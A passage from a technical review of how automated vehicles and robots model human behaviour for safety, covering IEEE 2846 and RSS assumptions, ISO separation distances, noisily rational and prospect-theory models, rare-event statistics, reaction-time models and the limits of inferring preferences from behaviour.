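The standard requires a model to take these bounds into account but does not give their values. IEEE cited two precedents for setting them by regulation. A German rule lets automated vehicles assume that the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would add five metres to the distance in the example above. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classes braking at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that figure applies to the automated vehicle's own braking, so it only indirectly limits what the vehicle should expect of others. According to the overview, no other regulation contained such assumptions at the time.

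IEEE appears to have left the values open mainly because they depend on context. It designed the scenarios to fit different speeds and operating conditions, and the overview lists support for regional differences in behaviour as a desirable attribute of a safety model. The available measurements also vary widely. A companion review of 30 technical documents found average pedestrian speeds of 1.5 and 1.93 m/s on crosswalks and a maximum of 4 m/s for joggers in a laboratory. It also found a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the world's best sprinters, for someone running across a junction outside the crossing. A bound based on walkers would leave out the joggers, and a bound that covered the fastest runner would require a car to allow for everyone at the kerb running at that speed.

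Because IEEE 2846 leaves the values open, a company could take every required assumption into account and still choose values that suit its product. The overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, but without values or pass marks the standard cannot be used to determine how much risk is acceptable. IEEE 3321 partly fills this gap. According to IEEE (2024), it gives methods for choosing values to suit a scenario and for checking them against the safety model's output. It is a recommended practice, and the company still chooses the values.

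This is not quite the regulation Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for, because the working group's eight voting members in May 2026 were all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox (IEEE, 2026). Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

The standard also has a narrow scope. It excludes errors of perception and prediction, and according to IEEE's working group page, it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost could crash even if its assumptions about cyclists were perfect.

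The 2022 edition is still in force. IEEE lists one amendment, IEEE 2846a, which covers additional scenarios and road users. Its approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the working group expected to issue the final text that summer.

### Keeping factory workers and robots apart

In factories, the usual model of a person is much simpler. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855, 2024) covers where to place light curtains, pressure mats and other devices that stop a machine when someone approaches. It defines the separation distance as the minimum distance needed between such a device and the danger zone so that no part of the body can get there before the hazard has ended.

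The distance depends mainly on an assumed approach speed and the time the whole system takes to make the machine safe. In the simplest case, it is the product of the two, plus allowances for factors such as how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts.

The same reasoning applies to machines that move. A robot with speed and separation control tracks where people are and changes its speed or path to keep far enough away. Suppose a mobile robot is heading towards a worker at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It takes 0.6 seconds to stop and travels 0.35 metres in that time. If the worker is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, she covers 0.96 metres in the same time. The robot must therefore begin to stop when they are at least 1.31 metres apart, before any allowance for outstretched arms or sensor error. If it slows to 0.5 m/s, it needs only about 0.67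 metres, so it can keep working closer to her.

This calculation assumes only that the worker approaches no faster than 1.6 m/s, not that she is rational. She could be reading her phone or trying to get hit, and the robot would still stop before she reached it.

Those numbers are invented for the example, but the standard sets fixed speeds for walking and for arm movements. The safety equipment maker Pilz notes that these speeds differ with the direction and type of approach. ISO describes the values as time-tested and proven in practice. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. A worker who ran at the robot at 4 m/s from 1.31 metres away would reach it while it was still moving.

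A bound on speed is enough here because people on foot are slow and a robot that has stopped is usually harmless. On the road, traffic is fast and a stopped car can be dangerous, so the designers of a robot car also have to assume something about whether other drivers will brake.

The factory model also depends on who is allowed into the building. ISO reissued both parts of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025, and *Robotics* (2025) is the current edition of the part that covers complete robot installations. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the revision absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists three forms of collaboration that came with it: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting the robot's power and force.

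According to ISO (2025), this part of the standard does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access. ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over. An employer can enforce such limits with a door and a badge reader, but a robot in a supermarket will have toddlers running near it.

### What the designer has to specify

Inala and colleagues object that an RSS designer must specify every action the robot may take in every scenario, which they consider very hard for robots in open-ended environments. They add that RSS formally defines acceptable actions for only a few scenarios, such as changing lanes.

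The RSS paper partly answers this objection, since it also has definitions for junctions, roundabouts, pedestrians, places with limited visibility and car parks without lanes. But each of these had to be worked out separately, and many rely on features of roads. A kitchen has no lanes or right-of-way rules for a robot to follow.

RSS also differs less from safety modulo fault than Inala and colleagues suggest, because the actions it permits depend on assumptions about people. For example, the robot's following distance depends on how hard the driver ahead might brake. An RSS designer therefore has to specify some limits on what others will do, as well as what the robot may do.

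Suppose a robot forklift and a human-driven one approach the same corner in a warehouse. Under RSS, someone must decide which aisle has priority and how each forklift should respond when they are too close. Under safety modulo fault, the designer decides how gently the human might brake in an emergency, and a shield computes when the robot has to give way. Under the factory rule, the designer needs only the top speed of the human's forklift and ensures the robot stops before the other could arrive. The factory rule requires the fewest assumptions about the driver, but it would stop the robot most often and would not prevent the driver from hitting the stopped robot.

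### Criticisms of the rules and their parameters

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) objects that RSS and a United Nations model of a careful driver are rule-based and can handle only one to three agents at a time. It proposes replacing such benchmarks with a large model trained on drone recordings of traffic. The model would also cover comfort, efficiency and energy use. This is still a proposal, and the paper does not test RSS.

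RSS deals reasonably with the number of agents. The robot works out its proper response to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never contradict each other. A rule requiring a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, for example, could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Additional cars therefore require more calculations but no new rules. This supports the safety claim but does not show that the robot would drive well in dense traffic.

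*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS on different grounds. It argues that the line between assertive driving, which RSS permits, and aggressive driving, which RSS forbids, depends on what a particular society accepts. It also points out that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion and not in formal logic, which makes it impossible to derive their logical consequences. It therefore restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

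Setting different parameters for different countries would partly answer the social objection. A regulator in a city where drivers routinely merge into small gaps could assume a shorter human response time or firmer braking. But somebody would still have to decide whether a common local habit is acceptable.

Data can help set the numbers but cannot settle that decision. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, cites a study that calibrated the model on car-following in recordings of ordinary driving. Like any standard based on average behaviour, such a calibration can copy drivers' bad habits. If drivers on a motorway usually follow at 25 metres when travelling at 20 m/s, the fitted parameters might count that distance as safe. It is safe only if the driver behind reacts within about 1.25 seconds and then brakes as hard as the car in front.

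## Probabilistic models of imperfectly rational people

A fixed limit on how hard a driver might brake only divides human actions into those a robot must guard against and those it may ignore. A probabilistic model represents how often people take each action, and it can also allow for mistakes, which the rational driver in safety modulo fault never makes while she still has a safe plan. The designer then has to decide how improbable an action must be before the robot can ignore it.

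### Better actions are more likely

The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, is the usual choice in robotics. In this model people choose better actions more often, but not always. If U(a) is the utility of action a, the probability that the person takes it is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

where the sum covers every available action a′. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At a beta of 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very high beta the person almost always picks the best one.

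Suppose a robot has started a left turn, and an oncoming driver can brake early, brake late, or fail to brake and hit the robot. With invented utilities of 0, −1 and −3, the model gives these probabilities:

| Driver's action | Utility | Probability at beta 1 | Probability at beta 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Brakes late | −1 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Does not brake | −3 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

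At a beta of 1, the driver hits the robot in about one encounter in 28, and at a beta of 3, in about one in 8,500. If the collision were infinitely bad, as Inala and colleagues assume, its probability would be zero at any beta above zero, so the model must assign it a finite utility.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's choice rule from mathematical psychology. Under that rule, each option has a positive desirability, and a person picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. An option twice as desirable as another is therefore twice as likely to be picked, whatever the other options are. The noisily rational model follows if desirability grows exponentially with utility.

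### Fitting utilities to recorded behaviour

Designers can't observe a driver's utilities, but they can estimate them from what drivers do. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the search is for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If every action were worth nothing, for example, any choice would be optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey, 2008) addresses this ambiguity. It describes each path by a few features, such as its length, and looks for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the recorded paths. Many distributions meet this condition, so it chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one.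 This distribution has the same exponential form as the noisily rational model.

A designer might write a driver's utility as a weighted sum of the delay and the hardness of braking, then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose drivers have two actions, and they give way in 73% of recorded cases and carry on in 27%. Giving way is then 2.7 times as likely, so beta times the difference in utility must be about 1. The data can't separate beta from the difference in utility, because a beta of 1 and a difference of 1 fit exactly as well as a beta of 2 and a difference of a half. A value of beta therefore means little without the utilities that go with it.

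Utility can also depend on what happens after the first action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) models a person walking across a room to a known goal. The utility of a step is minus the combined length of the step and the remaining route. If the goal is 5 metres away, a one-metre step towards it leaves 4 metres and one directly away leaves 6, so the step away has a utility 2 lower.

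### From probabilities to an assumed action set

The noisily rational model gives every action some probability, however absurd. A robot that guarded against every possible action would again have to plan for a hostile driver, against whom no turn is safe. Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and getting anything done, and leave the robot's designers or operators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

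The simplest solution is to include every action with a probability above some cut-off in the assumed action set and let the robot ignore the rest. With a cut-off of 0.01, the robot in the example must guard against all three actions at beta 1, so it can't rely on the driver to brake. At beta 3, the failure to brake drops out of the set and the robot may turn. A higher beta thus gives a narrower model. The failure to brake crosses the cut-off at a beta of about 1.46, and a modest error in fitting beta could put a driver on the wrong side of that value.

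A cut-off does not account for how bad the ignored action would be. In the earlier left-turn example, the robot's utility was 1 for completing the turn and minus 100,000 for a collision. With those values and a beta of 3, turning has an expected utility of about minus 11, so a robot that maximised expected utility would wait, while a robot with the cut-off would turn.

Ignoring improbable actions one at a time doesn't help either if there are many of them. If each of twenty different swerves had a probability of 0.5% and any of them would hit the robot, the cut-off would exclude them all, although together they have a probability of 10%. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting their small drone follow a path around the walking person only if the total probability of a collision along it is at most 1%. However, the assumed action set is then no longer fixed, because which human actions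 the drone ignores depends on where it plans to fly.

Both methods depend on beta. The drone re-estimates it while observing the person, but a designer who fixes it in advance has to choose one value that works for everyone the robot meets.

### The duplicate-options problem

Luce's rule treats every option as a separate competitor, even if two of them are nearly identical. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who can walk to a goal by two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the designer adds two more paths that are almost the same as the one on the right, the probability of going left falls to 0.25. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this fault in 1960, but it matters more for robots because human movement is continuous, so there are always countless slightly different ways of doing the same thing.

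The fault can change what a robot guards against. In the oncoming-driver example, suppose the designer divides "brakes early" into five slightly different braking rates, each with a utility of 0. At beta 1 the probability that the driver doesn't brake falls from 0.035 to 0.009, which is below the cut-off. The robot may now turn, although nothing about the driver has changed.

The repair that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS, divides each path's exponential term by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

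p(path) ∝ exp(U(path)) / (density of similar paths)

Two paths count as similar if their features are close, and a bandwidth parameter sets how close they must be. If the five braking rates count as fully similar, each gets a fifth of the weight, and the probability that the driver doesn't brake returns to 0.035.

Bobu and colleagues tested the two models on 80 people recruited online, excluding three for inattention. Everyone saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path around it. One group chose between a left path and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two extra paths on the right with the same length and number of turns, and 41% went left. From the first group's choices, the noisily rational model had predicted 23% for the second group, and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

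The result differed significantly from the noisily rational model's prediction but not from LESS's. With 37 people, this is good evidence against the old model but weaker evidence for the new one, because a sample that size can't distinguish 41% from nearby values. People also tended to prefer one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

LESS did not always help a robot learn what people wanted. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. LESS usually made the robot's conclusions more consistent when it learned from one person at a time and compared the demonstration with a small sample of alternative paths, but it made them less consistent when the robot learned from all twelve people together. LESS also needs a designer to choose the features that make two paths similar.

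### People who misjudge risk

In the noisily rational model, a worse action can never be more likely than a better one. The closest it comes to describing people who mostly choose badly is random choice, when beta is 0. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) argues that people do favour worse actions when the outcome is uncertain. The paper replaces the model's utilities with those of cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people misperceive both the size of an outcome and its probability.

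A gain of R feels like R^α and a loss of the same size like −λR^β′, where α and β′ lie between 0 and 1 and λ is above 1 for people who mind losses more than they value gains. The model also distorts probabilities. For losses, a probability p feels like

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ at 0.7, a 5% chance feels like about 11%, and a 95% chance like about 86%. For example, a driver at a yellow light can stop and lose $50 for certain, or carry on with a 5% chance that the light turns red and she gets a $500 ticket. Carrying on costs $25 on average, so it is the better choice. But if she perceives the chance as 11% and the money correctly, carrying on seems to cost about $55, so she stops. The model then puts these perceived utilities into the same exponential formula as before.

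Kwon and colleagues put a similar choice to 30 people in an online survey. Participants imagined they were returning a rental car late and approaching a traffic light. If they stopped, they would be fined for lateness, and if they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket. The chance of the light turning red was 5% or 95%. Participants were told the chance in some questions, could infer it from what had happened to earlier cars in others, and were given no figure in the rest. Half of the questions had an eight-second time limit.

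Most people chose to stop in every version, even when the light would rarely turn red and stopping had a worse average outcome. On a logarithmic measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better, the prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The whole difference came from the questions with a 5% chance. In separate questions where one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time, so the prospect-theory model's added complexity seems to matter mainly for close decisions.

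A second task involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who took part online preferred the stable tower, and ten people in the laboratory chose it in three quarters of trials. A robot that predicted they would choose the tower with the higher average kept reaching for the same cup as they did. A robot using the prospect-theory model got in their way less, and the pair finished sooner.

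These scores make the more complicated model look better than it is. It has several parameters that the noisily rational model lacks, and the researchers fitted and scored both models on the same choices. With only two options, a flexible model can reproduce almost any split between them. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the more complicated model could overfit when data are scarce.

Safety also depends on whether a model overestimates or underestimates people's caution. Kwon and colleagues motivate their model with a driver who speeds up to beat the light while a robot car is waiting to turn left. But the people in their survey were more cautious than the noisily rational model predicted, and the evidence that prospect theory can describe reckless drivers comes from choices they simulated. A model fitted to the cautious people in the survey would assign a lower probability to running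 the light, which might fall below the cut-off.

### Rare actions in recorded driving

Dangerous actions are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic, so a model can fit the data very well overall but predict the actions that cause crashes very poorly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, using recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from three continents. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and how uncertain that prediction was, then counted how often the actual acceleration was very different from the prediction.

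If the deviations followed a bell curve, one of more than five standard deviations would occur about six times in ten million predictions. On average, such deviations were about 71,000 times as common as that. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a shifted power law, under which the probability of a deviation of more than s standard deviations is

(1 + s/a)^(1/k)

with a positive and k negative. At one site on a German motorway they fitted a = 2.21 and k = −0.223 for acceleration and braking. That makes a deviation of more than five standard deviations about a 1 in 200 event, and one of more than ten about 1 in 2,100. Under a bell curve, the second would practically never happen. They report that traffic simulations using the power law produced crash rates consistent with real statistics. Some of the extreme deviations could still be tracking errors rather than sudden manoeuvres.

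The comparison was with bell curves, but Chen and colleagues list noisily rational models among those that underestimate rare dangers. Whether they do depends on the utilities. If utility falls with the square of the distance from the best action, the noisily rational formula gives a bell curve, which underestimates rare dangers. If utility falls with the logarithm of that distance, the formula gives a power law instead. A designer who chose the squared penalty for convenience would unintentionally exclude most emergency braking.

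Models that learn behaviour directly from recordings don't need utilities, but they too have few emergencies to learn from. *SAIL* (2026) describes predictors that are accurate in common conditions but much less accurate with abrupt lane changes, sudden obstacles and unpredictable pedestrians. Engineers can fill the gap by generating artificial dangerous scenes, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that the generator may keep producing a narrow subset of such scenes.

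A more realistic model of people doesn't necessarily produce a better robot. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained simulated robots against rule-based and learned models of people, in motorway driving and in handing over objects. Common measures of how closely a model resembled human data did not consistently predict how well a robot trained against it performed. Even when the researchers knew how the people in the test would behave, training the robot against different behaviour could work better. One possible reason is that a faithful copy of ordinary traffic seldom produces the encounters a robot most needs to practise. Because the people in the tests were also simulated, the study doesn't show which robots would do best among real people.

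### When people act

The models so far predict which action a person takes, but a driver who brakes half a second too late may crash despite choosing correctly. Evidence-accumulation models predict the timing as well. They treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, and the person acts when the total reaches a boundary. In a short time dt, the total D changes by

dD = v dt + σ dW

where v, the drift, is the strength of the evidence and σ dW is random noise. For a driver approaching a stopped car, the evidence might be looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in her eye. At a constant speed this rate roughly quadruples each time the distance halves, so the total creeps up at first and then climbs quickly. A fixed reaction time would miss this dependence on how fast the danger develops.

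*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to road users. Seven compared accumulation with a simpler rule, in which people respond once a cue passes a fixed threshold. Five of them favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. Only ten of the 28 tested a model on observations or conditions it had not been fitted to, and 23 share an author with the review.

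In dangerous situations, these models can predict that drivers will react later or earlier than they do. A 2017 model by Svärd and colleagues predicted that drivers in near-crashes would brake later than they did. A robot that relied on it would leave more room than it needed, which is inefficient but safe. A 2014 model by Markkula reproduced how people brake behind a slowing car but predicted braking too early behind a stationary one. That error is more dangerous, because a robot that stopped in its lane would overestimate how soon the driver behind would brake. A 2025 model by Huang and colleagues predicted when drivers would steer out of danger after the car ahead braked, but not after another car cut in.

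Some dangerous delays happen because the driver isn't looking. According to Bontje and colleagues, a later model by Svärd and colleagues fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it gave looming a reduced weight, rather than none, while the driver glanced away from the road.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also models the limits of perception, during the first seconds after a driver takes over from an automated system. The simulated driver misjudges distances, is especially averse to looming objects and acts after a delay. In a study with 41 people, a version that adjusted these limits to each driver in real time predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions without the adjustment.

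The simulated driver's errors in judging distance follow a bell curve that widens with range, up to a maximum. If its standard deviation were 1 metre at close range and 10 metres at 150 metres, it would be about 3.5 metres at 50 metres. The simulated driver would then misjudge that distance by more than 17 metres only about once in 1.1 million observations. But a real driver who is still looking at her phone when she takes the wheel may not see the other car.

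## What the models assume about how people decide

Every model discussed so far assumes something about what people want, how they weigh risks and what they expect the robot to do. Some of these assumptions fail in ordinary traffic, which affects what a robot can safely rely on.

### Infinitely bad accidents

Safety modulo fault gives every collision a utility of minus infinity. This doesn't work in a model where people maximise expected utility. If an action leads to a collision with probability p and otherwise has a utility of u, its expected utility is

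p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × u = −∞

for any p above zero. Suppose a driver thinks that turning left now carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. Waiting carries a 1 in 10 million chance, because somebody might run into the back of her car. Both actions have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does driving straight at the oncoming car. Since nearly everything a driver can do carries some risk, the model ranks nothing.

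Maximin avoids this problem as long as the driver has a plan that is safe against everything she anticipates. Without such a plan, maximin fails in the same way, which is why safety modulo fault needs a backup set. Inala and colleagues also mention a noisily rational version, based on each plan's worst-case utility. This version also fails if every plan might end in a collision, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

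People accept small risks to save time, as the impatient drivers recorded by Li and colleagues did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, describes a model of route choice fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. People's routes reflected trade-offs between safety, distance, traffic, hills and scenery. Someone who considered collisions infinitely bad would not give up any safety for better scenery.

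Choices like these put a rough upper limit on how heavily a driver weighs a collision. A driver who accepts a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision to save ten seconds acts as if a collision were no worse than a million seconds of waiting, or about 12 days. That is plausible if the collision only dents a door, but not if it kills someone.

One fix is to make the utility of a collision finite but very low. The model can then rank actions, but a driver in enough of a hurry will accept some risk of a crash. Another is to compare risks first and use other preferences only to break ties. But two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so a driver who decided this way would slow to walking pace if that made her even slightly safer.

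The best defence of the assumption is that it covers only collisions that could follow from robot actions the person anticipates. Suppose a driver follows 10 metres behind a robot at 20 m/s (72 km/h), reacts in one second and can brake at 6 m/s². If the robot slows at 2 m/s², she never gets closer than 8.5 metres, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², she hits it. If she anticipates only gentle braking, she satisfies the assumption, because she has a plan that avoids every collision she anticipates.

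This makes the assumption more realistic but harder to test, since almost any risky choice could come from failing to anticipate something. It also gives the designer a reason to choose a gentle backup action, because even careless drivers are likely to allow for one.

### Planning for the worst or for the average

The same driver can act differently under maximin than under expected utility. In the earlier left turn, the robot starts turning when she is 50 metres away and driving at 50 km/h, and it clears her lane about a third of a second before she arrives. If she can brake at 4 m/s², she needs 24 metres to stop, so after about 1.9 seconds she must either start braking or trust the robot to clear her lane in time.

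Suppose braking costs her 1 in time and comfort, a collision costs 1,000, and she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the robot will stop in her lane:

| Driver's action | Robot clears the lane | Robot stops in the lane | Worst case | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Keeps her speed | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −0.1 |

Maximin recommends braking. Expected utility recommends keeping her speed unless the chance that the robot stops is above 1 in 1,000.

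Some evidence on how people choose favours maximin. Most people in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues preferred the safe option, even when the risky one was better on average. But maximin predicts that they would stop at the traffic light even if the chance of a ticket were one in a billion, which is hard to believe. A maximin driver who thought any parked car might pull out would also slow down for every one she passed.

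Other people may underestimate rare dangers. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated an overconfident planner that exaggerates the chance of the most likely outcome. It took the shortest path to its goal, even though that path ran beside a large area of penalties it might slip into. An underconfident planner took a long detour to avoid penalties it would probably never have incurred. A robot will presumably meet drivers of both kinds, and neither maximin nor expected utility describes them all.

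A robot that plans for the worst is more cautious, but a designer who assumes that other people plan for the worst can build a bolder robot. In the example, suppose a child runs onto the crosswalk in the side street and the robot has to stop halfway through its turn. A driver who planned for the worst would already be braking, but one who maximised expected utility would be too close to stop and would hit the robot. A guarantee of safety modulo fault doesn't cover that collision, because the driver had a safe plan and did not follow it.

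Expected utility would describe this driver better, but it could support only a guarantee that collisions are rare. The designer could make them rarer by reducing how often the robot stops in somebody's lane, for example by having it wait to turn until the crosswalk beyond the turn is clear.

### What the person expects the robot to do

Two people can each act rationally and still collide if each expects the other to give way. Suppose a pedestrian and a driver reach a crosswalk at the same time, and each can yield or go. Each cell in the table below gives invented utilities, the pedestrian's first and the driver's second.

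| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |

A car or pedestrian that yields is delayed briefly, or for longer if both yield and have to sort out who goes first. If neither yields, the car hits the pedestrian, who suffers far more than the people in the car.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. This game has two in which nobody chooses at random. In one the pedestrian goes and the car yields, and in the other the car goes and the pedestrian yields. Rationality doesn't determine which will happen, so each side needs some idea of what the other will do. (In a third equilibrium both choose at random, and about one meeting in 25,000 ends in a collision.)

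The pedestrian's best choice depends on how likely she thinks the car is to keep going. If that probability is q, her expected utility is −1,000q if she goes and −2 + q if she yields, so she should go if q is below about 1 in 500. If one driver in a hundred fails to stop, going has an expected utility of −10 and yielding about −2, so she waits. If only one automated car in 100,000 fails to stop, going has an expected utility of −0.01, so she steps out.

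Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses a game of this kind to argue that reliably cautious cars will change how pedestrians behave. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* quotes his conclusion that such cars are "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken". In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), his summary of the argument, he observes that most pedestrians today yield to cars even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is never drunk or distracted and obeys the law, so pedestrians could cross "with impunity" wherever it has room to stop. They would also gain from behaving unpredictably, since a risk-averse car slows down for anyone who might step out.

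The argument assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated and that those cars have room to stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's warning that telling them apart from other cars will be difficult while human drivers share the road. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 35 km/h. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball had not tested the theory on a real automated car.

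If Millard-Ball is right, the main drawback of robots' caution will be lost time. A shielded robot that always brakes for pedestrians could remain safe but hardly move. He suggests that planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or could give the streets over to pedestrians.

Designers choose the assumed action set partly from recordings of how people behave around human drivers, which also creates a safety problem. For instance, responsibility-sensitive safety assumes that pedestrians will wait at a red light, but this assumption would become less accurate as pedestrians learned to trust self-driving cars.

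### Counting on other people to brake

A robot can also take advantage of careful people. If it correctly predicts that a driver will always brake to avoid a crash, it gains by going first. When the simulated robot of Inala and colleagues crossed a junction first, the manoeuvre was safe modulo fault, but the robot relied on the driver to brake slightly to let it through.

How hard the robot can make other drivers brake depends on the backup set. If the designer assumes that drivers in an emergency brake at 6 m/s² or harder, an oncoming car at 50 km/h needs only 16 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. The robot may then enter the lane when the car is less than 20 metres away. The harder the designer assumes people will brake, the more aggressively the robot can drive. Millard-Ball expects automated cars to cut in on each other because the other car will reliably brake, which could make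 congestion worse.

Robots that force other drivers to brake more often also cause more accidents, because people sometimes fail to brake in time. If drivers fail once in every 10,000 times, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each force ten drivers a day to brake will cause about one collision a day. If each robot forced only one driver a week to brake, the fleet would cause about one collision every ten weeks, but it would meet the same conditional standard in both cases.

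One fix is to limit how hard the robot may make anyone brake, by adding gentler braking to the backup set. But with a limit of 0.5 m/s², the robot may enter the lane only if the oncoming car is at least 193 metres away. The distance is this long because it allows for the robot stopping in the lane, although the robot would usually clear the lane before anyone had to brake.

The designer could instead set two limits, a strict one for the braking that the robot's plan requires and a looser one for emergencies. Suppose a robot travelling at 10 m/s merges in front of a driver doing 15 m/s and keeps its speed. She must brake at about 0.5 m/s² if it joins 25 metres ahead of her, and at 2.5 m/s² if it joins 5 metres ahead. A strict limit of 1 m/s² allows the first merge and forbids the second. The looser limit still allows the shield to rely on firmer braking if something goes wrong.

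But a robot that obeyed both limits could still push in at every junction. To discourage this, the designer could include other people's delays in the robot's utility. If the robot counted a driver's lost second as heavily as one of its own, it would cut in only when it saved more time than she lost. It would still push in, for instance, to save six seconds by delaying her two. Right-of-way rules would prevent this, but safety modulo fault was meant to avoid the need to write them.

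A limit on planned braking is probably the most useful of these repairs, because an engineer can verify it in each encounter. It does little about small, frequent impositions, so it works best with a penalty for delay. Neither repair should reduce the permitted demand to zero, or the robot may never get through a busy junction. Inala and colleagues say they assume that people have "a reasonable amount of time" to stop, and leave the designer to decide what is reasonable.

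### Telling preferences from mistakes

A designer cannot judge whether a person acted rationally without knowing what that person wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wanted, even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

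They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, the action the person takes in each state, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R. The theorem states:

for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

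The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, the person's policy. Any reward function is then compatible with what the person does.

Suppose a driver always brakes late at junctions. She may want to avoid collisions but judge distances badly, she may enjoy near misses and brake exactly when she means to, or she may brake out of habit, whatever she wants. She could even want to crash but plan very badly, since reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged. Watching her at more junctions would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same braking everywhere.

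Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring what a person wants from her behaviour. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function can generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out of habit, and in another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A realistic account must also specify her biases and how strong they are, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments, not a proof. The reversed explanation, in which she wants to crash and is bad at it, is about as simple as the realistic one.

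A designer who requires people to act rationally must therefore assume something about what they want, as the earlier case of the driver who rams the robot on purpose suggested. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that collisions have infinite disutility. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people must share some normative assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives.

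The problem also affects the noisily rational model. Economists use the same formula but, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive it from a person who always chooses her best option, for reasons that the observer can only partly see. In the earlier example with a beta of 1, the oncoming driver failed to brake in about one encounter in 28. Roboticists usually interpret these failures as mistakes, so a guarantee that covers only rational people excludes them. If she had an unseen reason each time, as the economists assume, the guarantee has to cover them, even though the data are the same.

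Most replies to the theorem add information or assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. A neural network could then learn the person's biases along with their preferences. In simulation, this sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planner's errors outweighed the benefit.

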